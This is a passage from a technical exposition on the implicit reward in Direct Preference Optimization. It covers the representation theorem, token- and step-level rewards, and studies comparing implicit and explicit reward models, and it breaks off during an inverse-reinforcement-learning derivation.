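The paper's main theorem is that every class of equivalent rewards has a member of the form β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this member. The result has the required form by the rearranged formula, and it stays in the class because β log Z(x) is constant for each prompt.

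Only one reward in the class has this form. Suppose two policies π and π′ gave equivalent rewards that differed by c(x). Then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) exp(c(x)/β) for every response. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the exponential must be 1 and c(x) must be 0. DPO's formula therefore fixes the constant for each prompt that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined.

The proof assumes that β is positive, that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, and that the policy can represent any distribution. Language models meet the second condition because their last step gives every token a probability above zero. The third is an idealisation, since a real network has a fixed architecture and a finite number of parameters.

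The theorem shows that DPO's formula, which writes the reward as a ratio of probabilities, can represent any pattern of preferences that a separate reward network could express. It doesn't show that training on a finite set of pairs will find the right reward, or that a DPO model and a separate network trained on the same pairs will agree about a new pair, and in practice they often disagree.

The formula also defines a reward for any two language models, even if neither was trained on preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses it to compare the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, treating the difference in their log-probabilities as a relative reward. Such a reward describes how one model differs from the other, and only preference data can connect it to what people want.

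The comparison gave too much weight to very unlikely tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it ten in a billion, the log-ratio is 2.3. A token whose probability doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 has a log-ratio of only 0.69. The largest rewards therefore tended to go to junk tokens that neither model would realistically produce. The theorem requires every response to have nonzero probability, which keeps the log-ratio finite but doesn't make it informative when both probabilities are tiny. To correct for the inflated rewards, the researchers multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities.

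### Scoring a pair

To score a response, a developer feeds the prompt and response through both models, adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens under each, subtracts the reference model's total from the policy's, and multiplies by β. With β = 0.1, a pair might look like this:

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −120 | −60 |
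| Log-probability under the policy | −115 | −62 |
| Difference | 5 | −2 |
| Implicit reward | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The chosen response's implicit reward is 0.7 higher than the rejected one's, which corresponds to a predicted preference of σ(0.7), or 67%. DPO training has made the chosen response about 148 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about one-seventh as probable.

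Using the policy's log-probability alone would reverse the result, since −62 is higher than −115. Log-probabilities fall with every added token and with unusual wording, so a long chosen answer can have a much lower probability than a short rejected one, before and after training. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes most of this effect and leaves the change that training made.

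Once the log-probabilities are fixed, changing β does not change the ranking. With β = 0.5, the same log-probabilities give rewards of 2.5 and −1, in the same order, though the predicted preference rises to 97%. During training, β affects how far the policy moves from the reference model. To predict a preference of 88%, the implicit rewards must differ by 2, which takes a difference in log-ratios of 20 when β = 0.1 but only 4 when β = 0.5. A smaller β therefore moves the policy further for the same predicted preference, and two DPO models trained with different values of β may rank a pair differently. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

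Scoring also requires the reference model used in DPO training, so a developer who publishes only the DPO model hasn't released everything needed to compute rewards. In the standard procedure, the reference model is the SFT model that generated the pairs. If that model isn't available, as with many public datasets, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a language model on the chosen responses and use that instead.

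Running the reference model as well roughly doubles the computation needed for scoring. The total time for best-of-N sampling rises by less, because generating the responses also takes time. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, compared total times using reward models based on Llama 8B. The implicit reward took about 50% longer than an ordinary reward model when a 7-billion-parameter model generated the responses, but only 10% longer when a 70-billion-parameter model did. They also found that omitting the reference model from scoring reduced accuracy only slightly in their mathematics tests, although results elsewhere are less favourable.

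### Why scores from different prompts don't compare

DPO fixes each prompt's constant by subtracting β log Z(x), which is high when the reference model already gives good answers. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model chooses equally between two answers to each prompt. On an easy prompt, both answers have a true reward of 5. The best policy leaves their probabilities unchanged, so both get an implicit reward of 0. On a hard prompt, the answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, and their implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. The better answer to the hard prompt therefore gets a higher implicit reward than both answers to the easy one, despite its lower true reward.

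Good responses can also have negative implicit rewards. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the implicit reward equals −β KL(π_ref‖π_θ), as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) note in *From r to Q*. This average is zero before training and negative once the policy differs from the reference model. If the developer has fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, those responses resemble its own output, so their average implicit reward should fall below zero too. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues observed this decline in a summarisation experiment, even as the gap between chosen and rejected responses widened. The decline doesn't reduce pairwise accuracy, but a developer who kept only responses with positive scores could throw away many of the good ones.

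### Dividing the reward among tokens

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum too:

r̂(x, y) = Σ β log[π_θ(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

Each token contributes a term to the implicit reward, which is positive if the policy assigns the token a higher probability than the reference model does. The original DPO derivation treats the whole response as a single action, so it doesn't give the individual terms a meaning. *From r to Q* does so by treating each token as an action. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the next token a leads to a new state s′.

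The value V(s) is the highest total reward that a policy can expect from state s onwards, after paying the KL penalty. For the best policy, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that

β log[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

A token's term is thus any immediate reward for that token plus the change in value from adding it to the response. Summing the terms over a whole response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is again β log Z(x).

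For example, a math problem might have a two-step solution, where each step is one token. The response earns a reward of 2 at the end if both steps are right and 0 otherwise. The reference model gets each step right half the time, and β = 1. The value is 0.95 at the start, rises to 1.43 after a correct first step, and drops to 0 after a wrong one.

| Response | Final reward | Term for step 1 | Term for step 2 | Implicit reward |
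|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps right | 2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| Only step 1 right | 0 | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 |
| Step 1 wrong | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

The two failed solutions have the same total, but in each one the loss falls on the step that went wrong. Reinforcement learning researchers call this credit assignment, and here it comes from a reward given only at the end.

We can't tell from the terms whether people value a step for itself or for what it leads to, because moving some of the final reward to step 1 wouldn't change the total reward of any complete response or any preference between responses. The equivalence classes are therefore larger at the token level. Each class contains all rewards that differ from one another only by a function of the new state minus the same function of the old one, plus the usual constant per prompt. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that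 DPO's formula can still represent every class.

This account describes the best policy, whose token probabilities reflect every possible continuation. DPO's training data contains only a few complete responses per prompt, and its loss depends only on each response's total reward. A network that put a failed solution's whole −0.95 on the last token would fit that solution's label just as well. Whether a trained model assigns the penalty to the right tokens is an empirical question.

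The evidence in *From r to Q* is encouraging but limited. The researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and turned the entry-level job into a management position. The token rewards identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. The paper gives two similar cases, in which the wrong tokens were "busted knee" and "iPhone". These are only a few examples with conspicuous errors, and the researchers call for a larger study.

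They also tested the theory's prediction that beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step and extends the most probable ones, should improve the output. The prediction follows because, when the token equation is summed, the most probable response under the best policy is also the one with the highest sum of reward and β times the reference model's log-probability. With five beams, the summaries' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries grew much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers attribute to over-optimising an imperfect reward.

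This use of the policy's own probability is consistent with the scoring example. In that example, the reward plus β times the reference log-probability is −11.5 for the chosen response and −6.2 for the rejected one, so the search would favour the rejected response. This kind of search favours text that is likely under the reference model, whereas a reward model should score text regardless of that likelihood.

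### Step rewards for reasoning

In mathematics and programming, a reward for each reasoning step is more useful than one for each token. An outcome reward model scores a finished solution, while a process reward model scores every step. Step labels take a lot of work or computation to produce. One automatic method estimates whether a step is sound by generating several continuations from it and checking how many reach the right answer. Yuan and colleagues calculate that with ten steps and eight continuations per step, this method requires 80 extra solutions for each problem.

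They avoid this cost by adding up the implicit reward over the tokens in each step. The sum up to step t has an exact meaning for any two language models:

q_t = β log E[exp(r̂(x, y)/β)]

The average covers all the ways the reference model might continue the partial solution. Because of the exponential, q_t lies between the average and the maximum of the final implicit reward over these continuations, and a smaller β brings it closer to the maximum. In the two-step example, a correct first step can lead to a final implicit reward of 1.05 or −0.95. The average is 0.05, the maximum is 1.05, and q_1 is 0.48. Each step's reward is the change in q from the previous step.

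Yuan and colleagues present this as a way to get step rewards without labeling individual steps. The identity guarantees that the partial scores are consistent with the model's own final scores, but not that those final scores are right. They may well be wrong for continuations unlike anything in the training data.

The identity doesn't depend on the loss either, so Yuan and colleagues could train the log-ratio with several objectives. One of them, cross-entropy, needs only solutions labeled correct or incorrect, not pairs, and uses σ(r̂) as the predicted probability that a solution is correct. With this loss, the zero point of the implicit reward does matter. Since probabilities sum to one, the policy can't make every response more likely than the reference model does. If the reference model always answers a problem correctly, some correct solutions must score zero or below.

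For the experiment, the researchers generated eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems and checked the final answers. The trained models then chose among 4, 16 or 64 new solutions from each of three language models, ranking each solution by its weakest step. Averaged over the nine combinations, the accuracy of the chosen solutions was as follows:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
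| Implicit reward trained with DPO | 50.4 |
| Implicit reward trained with cross-entropy | 48.4 |
| Math-Shepherd (automatic step labels) | 47.8 |
| AutoPSV (step labels from a trained verifier) | 45.7 |

All four learned from the same problems and solutions, and Math-Shepherd needed about 38 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. A lead of 2.6 points is modest with 500 test problems, but matching the step-labelled methods with so little computation would already be useful. The experiment doesn't show that the ratio form caused the lead, because it included no ordinary outcome reward model trained on the same data.

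The same models were poor at solving problems themselves. The starting model answered 45.2% of the test problems correctly, but only 25.8% after DPO training. A third objective, KTO, gave the weakest reward tested, yet it was the only one to improve the policy, to 46.6%. In theory, DPO's policy is the best one for its implicit reward, but in this experiment the ratio between the two models ranked solutions well even though the policy generated worse ones.

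In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui and colleagues (2025) introduced PRIME, which uses the implicit reward for reinforcement learning rather than for ranking finished solutions. The policy generates several solutions to a problem, and a checker marks the final answers. Comparing a second language model, the reward model, with a reference model gives a reward for each token. Training combines these rewards with the checker's marks and, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, compares each solution with the average of the others for the same problem. This comparison cancels the constant that makes implicit rewards incomparable across prompts. Training also updates the reward model on the marked solutions, so it keeps learning from the policy's current output and needs no separate training phase.

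PRIME raised performance on reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% on average over the SFT model. That gain comes from the whole reinforcement learning stage, including the checker's marks, so it can't be credited to the token rewards alone. Cui and colleagues report that the resulting model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with a tenth of its training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) reports, however, that DeepSeek's researchers found that the extra computation for process rewards in general outweighed the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning. Implicit rewards remove the need for step labels, but running the reward model still takes extra computation.

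Later work has changed the unit that receives the reward. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) applies token rewards to machine translation. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) scores each action a language model takes during a task, using a DPO-style loss on pairs of complete attempts. The reference model is the previous version of the policy, so the baseline changes during training. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) scores whole turns of a conversation and cites theoretical work suggesting that token-level implicit rewards fit their training data well but often generalise poorly.

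A more direct test is whether implicit rewards can find the faulty step in a solution. ProcessBench measures this with step-level annotations by human experts (*Beyond Pipelines*, 2025). *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that the method of Yuan and colleagues reached an average F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy) of only 23.8 out of 100 when it judged each step by the whole solution so far, and 25.4 when it judged each step by its own tokens. A reward that helps pick the best of 64 solutions can therefore still be poor at locating errors. The paper's alternative method, which learns the value of partial solutions, scored higher in both cases.

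## Why an implicit reward and an explicit reward come apart in training

The representation theorem for DPO assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability and that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. It doesn't determine which reward training will find when many rewards fit the same preference pairs. Researchers have traced the differences between RLHF and DPO to violations of each assumption and to this ambiguity in the reward. Some explanations concern the policy that DPO produces, while others concern the accuracy of its implicit reward, and an explanation of one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

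### Probability on responses outside the data

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a constructed example in which a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives y1 and y2 a probability of 0.5 each and never produces y3. The preference data contain one pair, in which y1 is preferred to y2.

If a and b are the trained policy's probabilities of y1 and y2, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), because the two reference probabilities are equal and cancel. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when b = 0, for any positive a. The probability of y3 doesn't appear in the loss.

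| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Policy from RLHF | 1 | 0 | 0 |

RLHF can't produce the middle policy because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, and no finite reward can turn a probability of 0 into 0.9. RLHF approaches the policy in the last row as the fitted margin between y1 and y2 grows without limit. Xu and colleagues use the example to prove that, under exact optimisation, the policies RLHF can reach are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

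The strict difference depends on that zero. A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) includes a lemma that any policy is the KL-regularised optimum of its own implicit reward if it only produces responses that the reference model can produce. Suppose the reference probabilities were 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. RLHF would then also reach the middle policy if the reward of y3 exceeded that of y1 by 6.1β, which is 0.61 when β = 0.1. The Bradley-Terry loss allows this reward gap because the data contain no comparison with y3.

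The two methods still differ in when they apply the KL penalty. With the same reference probabilities, a policy of 0.9, 0.009 and 0.091 has the same DPO loss as one of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.899, because both make y1 a hundred times as probable as y2. However, their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.70 and 3.88. RLHF samples responses from the policy during training, so it would penalize the second policy more. Standard DPO evaluates only the responses in its dataset, so it doesn't penalize the extra divergence.

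DPO's derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty, but the loss itself doesn't measure KL divergence. Lambert and colleagues list among the unknowns of reward-model training that KL distance regularises DPO models but not classifiers, which fits the derivation better than the loss. A larger β reduces how far the policy must move to fit a given preference, but it doesn't firmly limit that movement when each pair has only one label. A classifier has no KL penalty either, but in RLHF the penalty comes in the next stage. Lambert and colleagues also mention that developers usually train classifiers for one epoch and DPO models for more, which could also cause differences between them.

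Xu and colleagues tested the mechanism with eight prompts, eight responses and small networks, leaving many responses out of the preference pairs. DPO raised the probability of one omitted response from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also scored some omitted responses highly, but PPO with its KL penalty kept their probabilities low. The failure can therefore occur under ordinary gradient training, though a toy problem can't show how common it is. Both kinds of reward were wrong about unseen responses, so this mechanism better explains why the policies differ than why the rewards differ in pairwise accuracy.

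### When one of the models is too limited

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a model can't represent its target. They first assume infinite data and perfect optimisation, so any remaining differences come from what the models can't represent. They judge each policy by its true average reward minus the KL penalty.

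| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy model can represent the best policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

One example proves both middle rows. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reference model gives them equal probability. A limited model's features for the third response lie halfway between its features for the other two, so it must score the third response at exactly the average of the other two scores.

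Suppose the policy has this limit. Comparisons between the first and third responses raise the first response's implicit reward, which forces the second's down relative to the third. Comparisons between the second and third have an equal and opposite effect. The DPO loss is lowest when all three responses have the same implicit reward, so the policy stays uniform. An unrestricted reward network learns the true rewards. The best available policy under those rewards, which RLHF then optimises for, puts nearly all the probability on one of the good responses. With β = 0.1, DPO's uniform policy scores 0.67 on the penalised objective, while RLHF's scores about 0.89.

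If the reward network is limited instead, it learns a constant reward, so RLHF returns the uniform reference policy. In this case, DPO with an unrestricted policy recovers the true preferences.

A limited policy also makes the implicit reward sensitive to which pairs the developer collects. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes DPO as a search among the rewards its policy can express for the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Suppose that, in the same example, comparisons of the first and third responses are three times as common as comparisons of either other pair. The best DPO fit places the first response 0.23 above the third and the second response 0.23 below the third, even though people prefer the second to the third 73% of the time. The true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry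 model, so this reversal comes entirely from the policy's limit. An explicit reward network with the same limit would produce the same reversal.

So the theory favours whichever method has the less limited model, and Shi and colleagues argue that this is usually the reward model. A reward network only has to score a finished response, while the policy's token probabilities also have to reflect the value of every partial response. They point out that developers have used small reward models to train large policies with acceptable results. That makes their view plausible, but the argument is informal, and a scalar reward model also has to learn a difficult function when the correctness of an answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

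The researchers tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. RLHF did better with the limited policy and an online version of DPO did better with the limited reward model, which confirms that the direction of the gap can change. Because the researchers imposed these limits themselves, the experiment doesn't show which limit matters more when developers train an entire modern model for both purposes.

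### When the preference data are limited

With finite data, training may fail to reach a target that the model can represent. Shi and colleagues cite bounds by Nika and colleagues (2024) for linear rewards and for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in their features, up to normalisation. With n preference pairs, the error from limited data is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/n for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the dimensions of the reward and policy models. A smaller β increases DPO's error.

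These rates don't favour RLHF in every case. With 10,000 pairs and β = 1, and ignoring constants, they are 0.32 for RLHF and 0.10 for DPO if the reward model and the policy both have a dimension of 1,000. If the policy needs 10,000 dimensions, DPO's figure rises to 1.0. RLHF's advantage in this comparison therefore depends on the reward being much simpler than the policy.

Shi and colleagues prove that a gap can arise even when the dimensions are equal. In their task, a response has two tokens, and the first token's reward depends on only k of its d features. An explicit reward model can use this sparsity. DPO's target for the first token also includes the value of what the reference model may produce next, which can depend on all d features. The reward model's error is at most of order √(k log d / n), up to logarithmic terms, while DPO's is at least of order d/n.

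With d = 1,000 and k = 5, and again ignoring constants, the expressions compare as follows:

| Preference pairs | Explicit reward, upper bound | DPO implicit reward, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The bounds show that the explicit reward has a smaller error only in the first row. In the second row, DPO's lower bound is below the explicit reward's upper bound, so either error could be larger. The explicit reward's guarantee also relies on an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes unnecessary weights to zero. The usual Bradley-Terry loss has no such penalty, so the theorem describes what a well-designed reward estimator can achieve, and ordinary reward-model training may do worse.

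The same team trained both kinds of reward on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs about safety and general quality. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs, and the explicit rewards did better than the implicit ones as the number of pairs fell. This is consistent with the theorem, but the experiment doesn't establish whether sparsity was the reason, because a reward that relies too heavily on particular words would also do worse with fewer examples.

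### What the score is computed from

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit and implicit reward models trained from the same language model on the same preference pairs with the same loss. They differ only in how they calculate the score. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the network's internal vector at the end of the response. The implicit reward depends on the probability of each token in the response, which the network computes from its internal vector at the preceding token.

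For their theory, they hold these vectors fixed and train only the last layer. After a training step on one pair, an explicit reward model changes its score for any other response in proportion to the inner product of

h(new response) and h(chosen response) − h(rejected response),

where h is the vector for a prompt and response. The words matter only through these vectors. If "Certainly" and "Yes" have similar vectors as answers to a question, a step that raises the score of "Yes" will tend to raise the score of "Certainly" too.

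The implicit reward, by contrast, can fail on tokens that did not appear in the training responses. Suppose every training response is a single token, with "Yes" chosen and "No" rejected. The last layer holds one row of weights per token in the vocabulary. The term that normalises the probabilities cancels when the loss compares the two responses, so training changes only the rows for "Yes" and "No". The rows for a new pair, "Certainly" and "Never", do not change, so the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. Their implicit rewards are therefore always equal, and the reward model does no better than chance on this pair.

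Razin and colleagues prove this for any test set made of unseen tokens, provided the vectors are fixed, responses have one token and both reward models can fit the training data. Under the same conditions, the explicit reward model eventually ranks a new pair correctly if the widest-margin boundary between the training responses also separates the new ones. This is an advantage only if the language model's vectors already capture the relevant meaning.

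In longer responses, training on a chosen answer can lower the implicit reward of a new answer that means the same. The change is a sum over pairs of positions, one in the chosen response and one in the new response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two preceding contexts by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. Suppose both contexts give "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Certainly" 0.4 and a third token 0.1. If the chosen response has "Yes", the coefficient is 0.42 when the new response also has "Yes", −0.48 when it has "Certainly", and −0.08 when it has a token that is very unlikely in both contexts. The coefficient is most negative for the synonym because it competes with "Yes" for the same probability. The rejected response contributes terms of the opposite sign. The chosen and rejected responses' terms cancel exactly in a comparison between two unseen one-token answers, but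 they needn't cancel in longer text.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

To test this, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, which they marked as chosen, and four that disagree. They then trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Every reward model was 100% accurate on the original responses. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit reward models stayed at 100%, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%.

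An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit rewards ranked nearly every pair backwards, which fits the prediction that training can lower the reward of a synonym. It is also an extreme test, since eight fixed responses give a model little reason to learn anything except their wording. A second set of experiments used ordinary preference data and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained all of each network's parameters. One group of reward models learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and another from RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. Average accuracies, in per cent, were:

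| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

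The RewardMATH results support the explanation well. Both kinds of reward did equally well on familiar data, but the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell almost to chance on a different set of mathematics pairs. The UltraFeedback results are harder to interpret. The explicit rewards led by 10.6 points on the original test pairs but by only 6.3 after the researchers changed the wording. If wording were the whole cause, the lead should have grown. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test responses already differ in wording from the training responses. That is reasonable, but then we can't tell from the lead on the original pairs whether the implicit rewards rely on wording or have other weaknesses, such as a need for more data.

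The third row goes against the general claim that implicit rewards generalise worse. After training on chat, implicit rewards were 9.9 points more accurate than explicit rewards on mathematics and code. A reliance on wording explains why explicit rewards might lose their advantage when the subject changes, but not why implicit rewards should become more accurate than explicit ones. Razin and colleagues leave this question open and expect other factors to contribute. Shi and colleagues cite the same results to support their claim that DPO learns worse rewards from limited data, but that claim doesn't explain why implicit rewards did better here either.

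Experiments by Razin and colleagues rule out two simpler explanations for the gap. The first is that an implicit reward uses vectors from the middle of a response, which might be misleading before the response is complete. The second is that it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. They trained explicit reward models on all the intermediate vectors, and implicit ones without a reference model, and neither change accounted for the gap. They also tested a third kind of reward model, in which the language model is prompted to judge whether a response is good and the probability of "Yes" is the score. It behaved much like the explicit models. Its score is also a token probability, so the gap seems to come from scoring the response's own tokens.

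*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests how reward models generalise across diverse preferences, gives weaker evidence in the same direction. The implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B DPO averaged 55.4, while four explicit reward models of similar size scored between 61.9 and 70.0. The models differ in training data and starting model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward's form.

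### Whether judging requires generating

A rival explanation is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. DPO trains one model both to score and to generate responses, so its implicit reward might suffer because the model has to learn the harder task, while an explicit reward model only has to score responses. Swamy and colleagues (2025) used a gap of this kind to explain why policies trained with DPO often do worse than those trained with RLHF.

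Razin and colleagues prove that a model's implicit reward can rank solutions accurately even if the model can't reliably generate correct ones. Suppose the reference model gives all correct solutions to a problem a combined probability of one in a billion. If we multiply the probability of each correct solution by e² ≈ 7.4 and rescale so that all probabilities sum to one, then with β = 0.1, every correct solution has an implicit reward 0.2 higher than every incorrect one. The model still produces a correct solution only about seven times in a billion attempts. In general, a margin of δ can be reached without increasing the total probability of correct solutions by more than a factor of exp(δ/β).

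The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Razin and colleagues therefore trained reward models, starting from a language model with 1 billion parameters, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no efficient method is known for finding one in every network. The implicit rewards identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs and the explicit rewards in 98.0%. The models behind the implicit rewards generated no correct routes, even for networks in the training set.

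This is strong evidence against the conjecture as an explanation of pairwise accuracy. As Razin and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't refute the version about policies, because a policy that recognises correct answers but can't produce them is still a poor policy. It also doesn't settle Shi and colleagues' argument that DPO must learn a more complicated function. Even if a model doesn't have to learn to generate good answers, it may still need more data to learn the right log-ratios.

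### Changing the loss and collecting new pairs

One approach is to keep the implicit reward but train it with a different loss. Shi and colleagues show that, for a reward that will determine a policy, the ideal loss is the squared error in the reward difference between two responses sampled from that policy. The Bradley-Terry loss compares preference probabilities instead, and these barely change with errors in a reward difference that is already large.

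Shi and colleagues suggest online IPO as an alternative. It samples new pairs from the current policy and trains the difference in implicit rewards to equal half the difference between the two responses' probabilities of winning. If y1 always beats y2, the target is 0.5, so training no longer drives the difference in implicit rewards towards infinity. On a fixed dataset, however, this loss wouldn't solve the problem in the three-response example, because it would determine the ratio of y1's probability to y2's but leave y3's probability unconstrained. Shi and colleagues cite earlier successes with such losses but don't run their own tests.

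Sampling new pairs addresses y3 more directly. If a policy drifts towards y3, its new samples will often contain y3, and labellers can compare it with y1. Shi and colleagues find a case in which this online form of DPO beats both RLHF and ordinary DPO, even though the reward and policy models have identical limits. They also prove that, with a suitable way of sampling pairs, online DPO approximately optimises the true penalised reward. The approximation can worsen as the rewards grow. When they multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4 in their GPT-2 experiments, RLHF gained a clear advantage at the largest multiplier.

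New data can't expand what a limited policy is able to represent. In another three-response example, with true rewards of 12, 12 and 0, Shi and colleagues calculated that online and ordinary DPO reach the same inferior policy, while RLHF finds the best available policy. Both this result and online DPO's win come from numerical calculations rather than a general proof.

Online data might also make the implicit reward rely less on wording, since new samples would include more ways of expressing the same answer. Razin and colleagues trained only on fixed datasets, so their experiments don't test this. Their theorem suggests that the training responses themselves would have to vary, because in the one-token case, more prompts with the same few answers would leave the weights for every other token unchanged.

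## Adding demonstrations to the reward objective

A demonstration has no rejected response, so neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the DPO loss can use it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the policy's own output in place of the rejected response, since a reward that explains the demonstrators' behaviour has to score their responses higher than others the policy might write.

### A reward from demonstrations alone

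Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, apply a maximum-likelihood version of IRL to language models. For any reward r_φ, let π_φ be the policy that is best for it, with the usual KL penalty. Training then looks for the reward parameters φ that make the demonstrations most probable under that policy:

maximise E[log π_φ(y|x)] over the demonstrations,

where π_φ maximises E_π[r_φ(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

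SFT maximises the same log-probability, but it adjusts the policy directly. Here training adjusts the reward, and the policy follows from it.

The formula for the best policy, from DPO's derivation, gives the log-likelihood of one demonstration:

log π_φ(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r_φ(x, y)/β − log Z_φ(x)

A higher reward for the demonstration increases the second term, but higher rewards for other responses increase Z_φ(x), which counts against the likelihood. The gradient of log Z_φ(x) is the average gradient of r_φ/β over the policy's own responses, so

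∇ log π_φ(y|x) = (1/β) × [∇r_φ(x, y) − E_{y′∼π_φ} ∇r_φ(x, y′)]

Each training step raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of the policy's samples. These samples lose reward because the policy produces them more often than the demonstrators do, not because anyone has judged them to be bad.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and eight of ten demonstrators wrote A. Let β = 1, and let the reference model assign each response a probability of 0.5. When the rewards are equal, the policy produces A half the time, so the gradient pushes A's reward up with a strength of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and B's down by the same amount. Training stops when the policy produces A 80% of the time, which happens when A's reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than B's.

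SFT would also end at 80%. If the reward can take any value, π_φ can be any policy that the reference model supports, as DPO's representation theorem implies, and the most likely policy is the same in both cases. IRL gives a different policy only if something limits the reward. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* illustrates this with three responses, a uniform reference model, a single demonstration of y3 and a reward that must lie between 0 and R. SFT gives y3 a probability of 1. IRL gives it e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β)) and divides the rest equally between the other two. (The paper's table has 2 instead of 1 in the numerators for those two, which makes the three probabilities add up to more than one.)

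The paper presents this as an advantage, since a pretrained model's other responses may be worth keeping. But the benefit depends entirely on the cap. With R = 1 and β = 1, y3 gets probability 0.58, but with β = 0.1 it gets 0.9999, which is almost the same as SFT. A real reward network has no explicit cap. Its shared parameters restrict which rewards it can express, and nobody can predict whether that restriction helps.

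Zeng and colleagues make a different case for IRL. A policy trained by imitation may produce a token that no demonstrator would have written, and then have to continue from text unlike anything in its training data. They cite a classic result in which the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length. A reward that captures what the demonstrators wanted could still guide the policy on such text. However, they also cite 2024 work by Foster, Block and Misra, who show that the guarantees for imitation don't deteriorate with length if training minimises the SFT loss exactly. Real training doesn't, so the question remains open, but the quadratic bound alone is a weak argument against SFT.

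The clearest gain is a reward that developers can use to rank new responses. Zeng and colleagues report that a reward learned from demonstrations by IRL ranked RewardBench pairs more accurately than the log-probabilities of the SFT model it started from.

### Alternating between reward and policy

The gradient requires samples from the best policy for the current reward, and this policy changes whenever the reward does. Finding it exactly after every step would be far too slow. DPO's derivation suggests a way round this, because it shows that −log Z_φ(x) is the smallest value that KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[r_φ]/β can take. Substituting this into the likelihood, and dropping the reference term that doesn't depend on φ, turns the two-level problem into a single expression:

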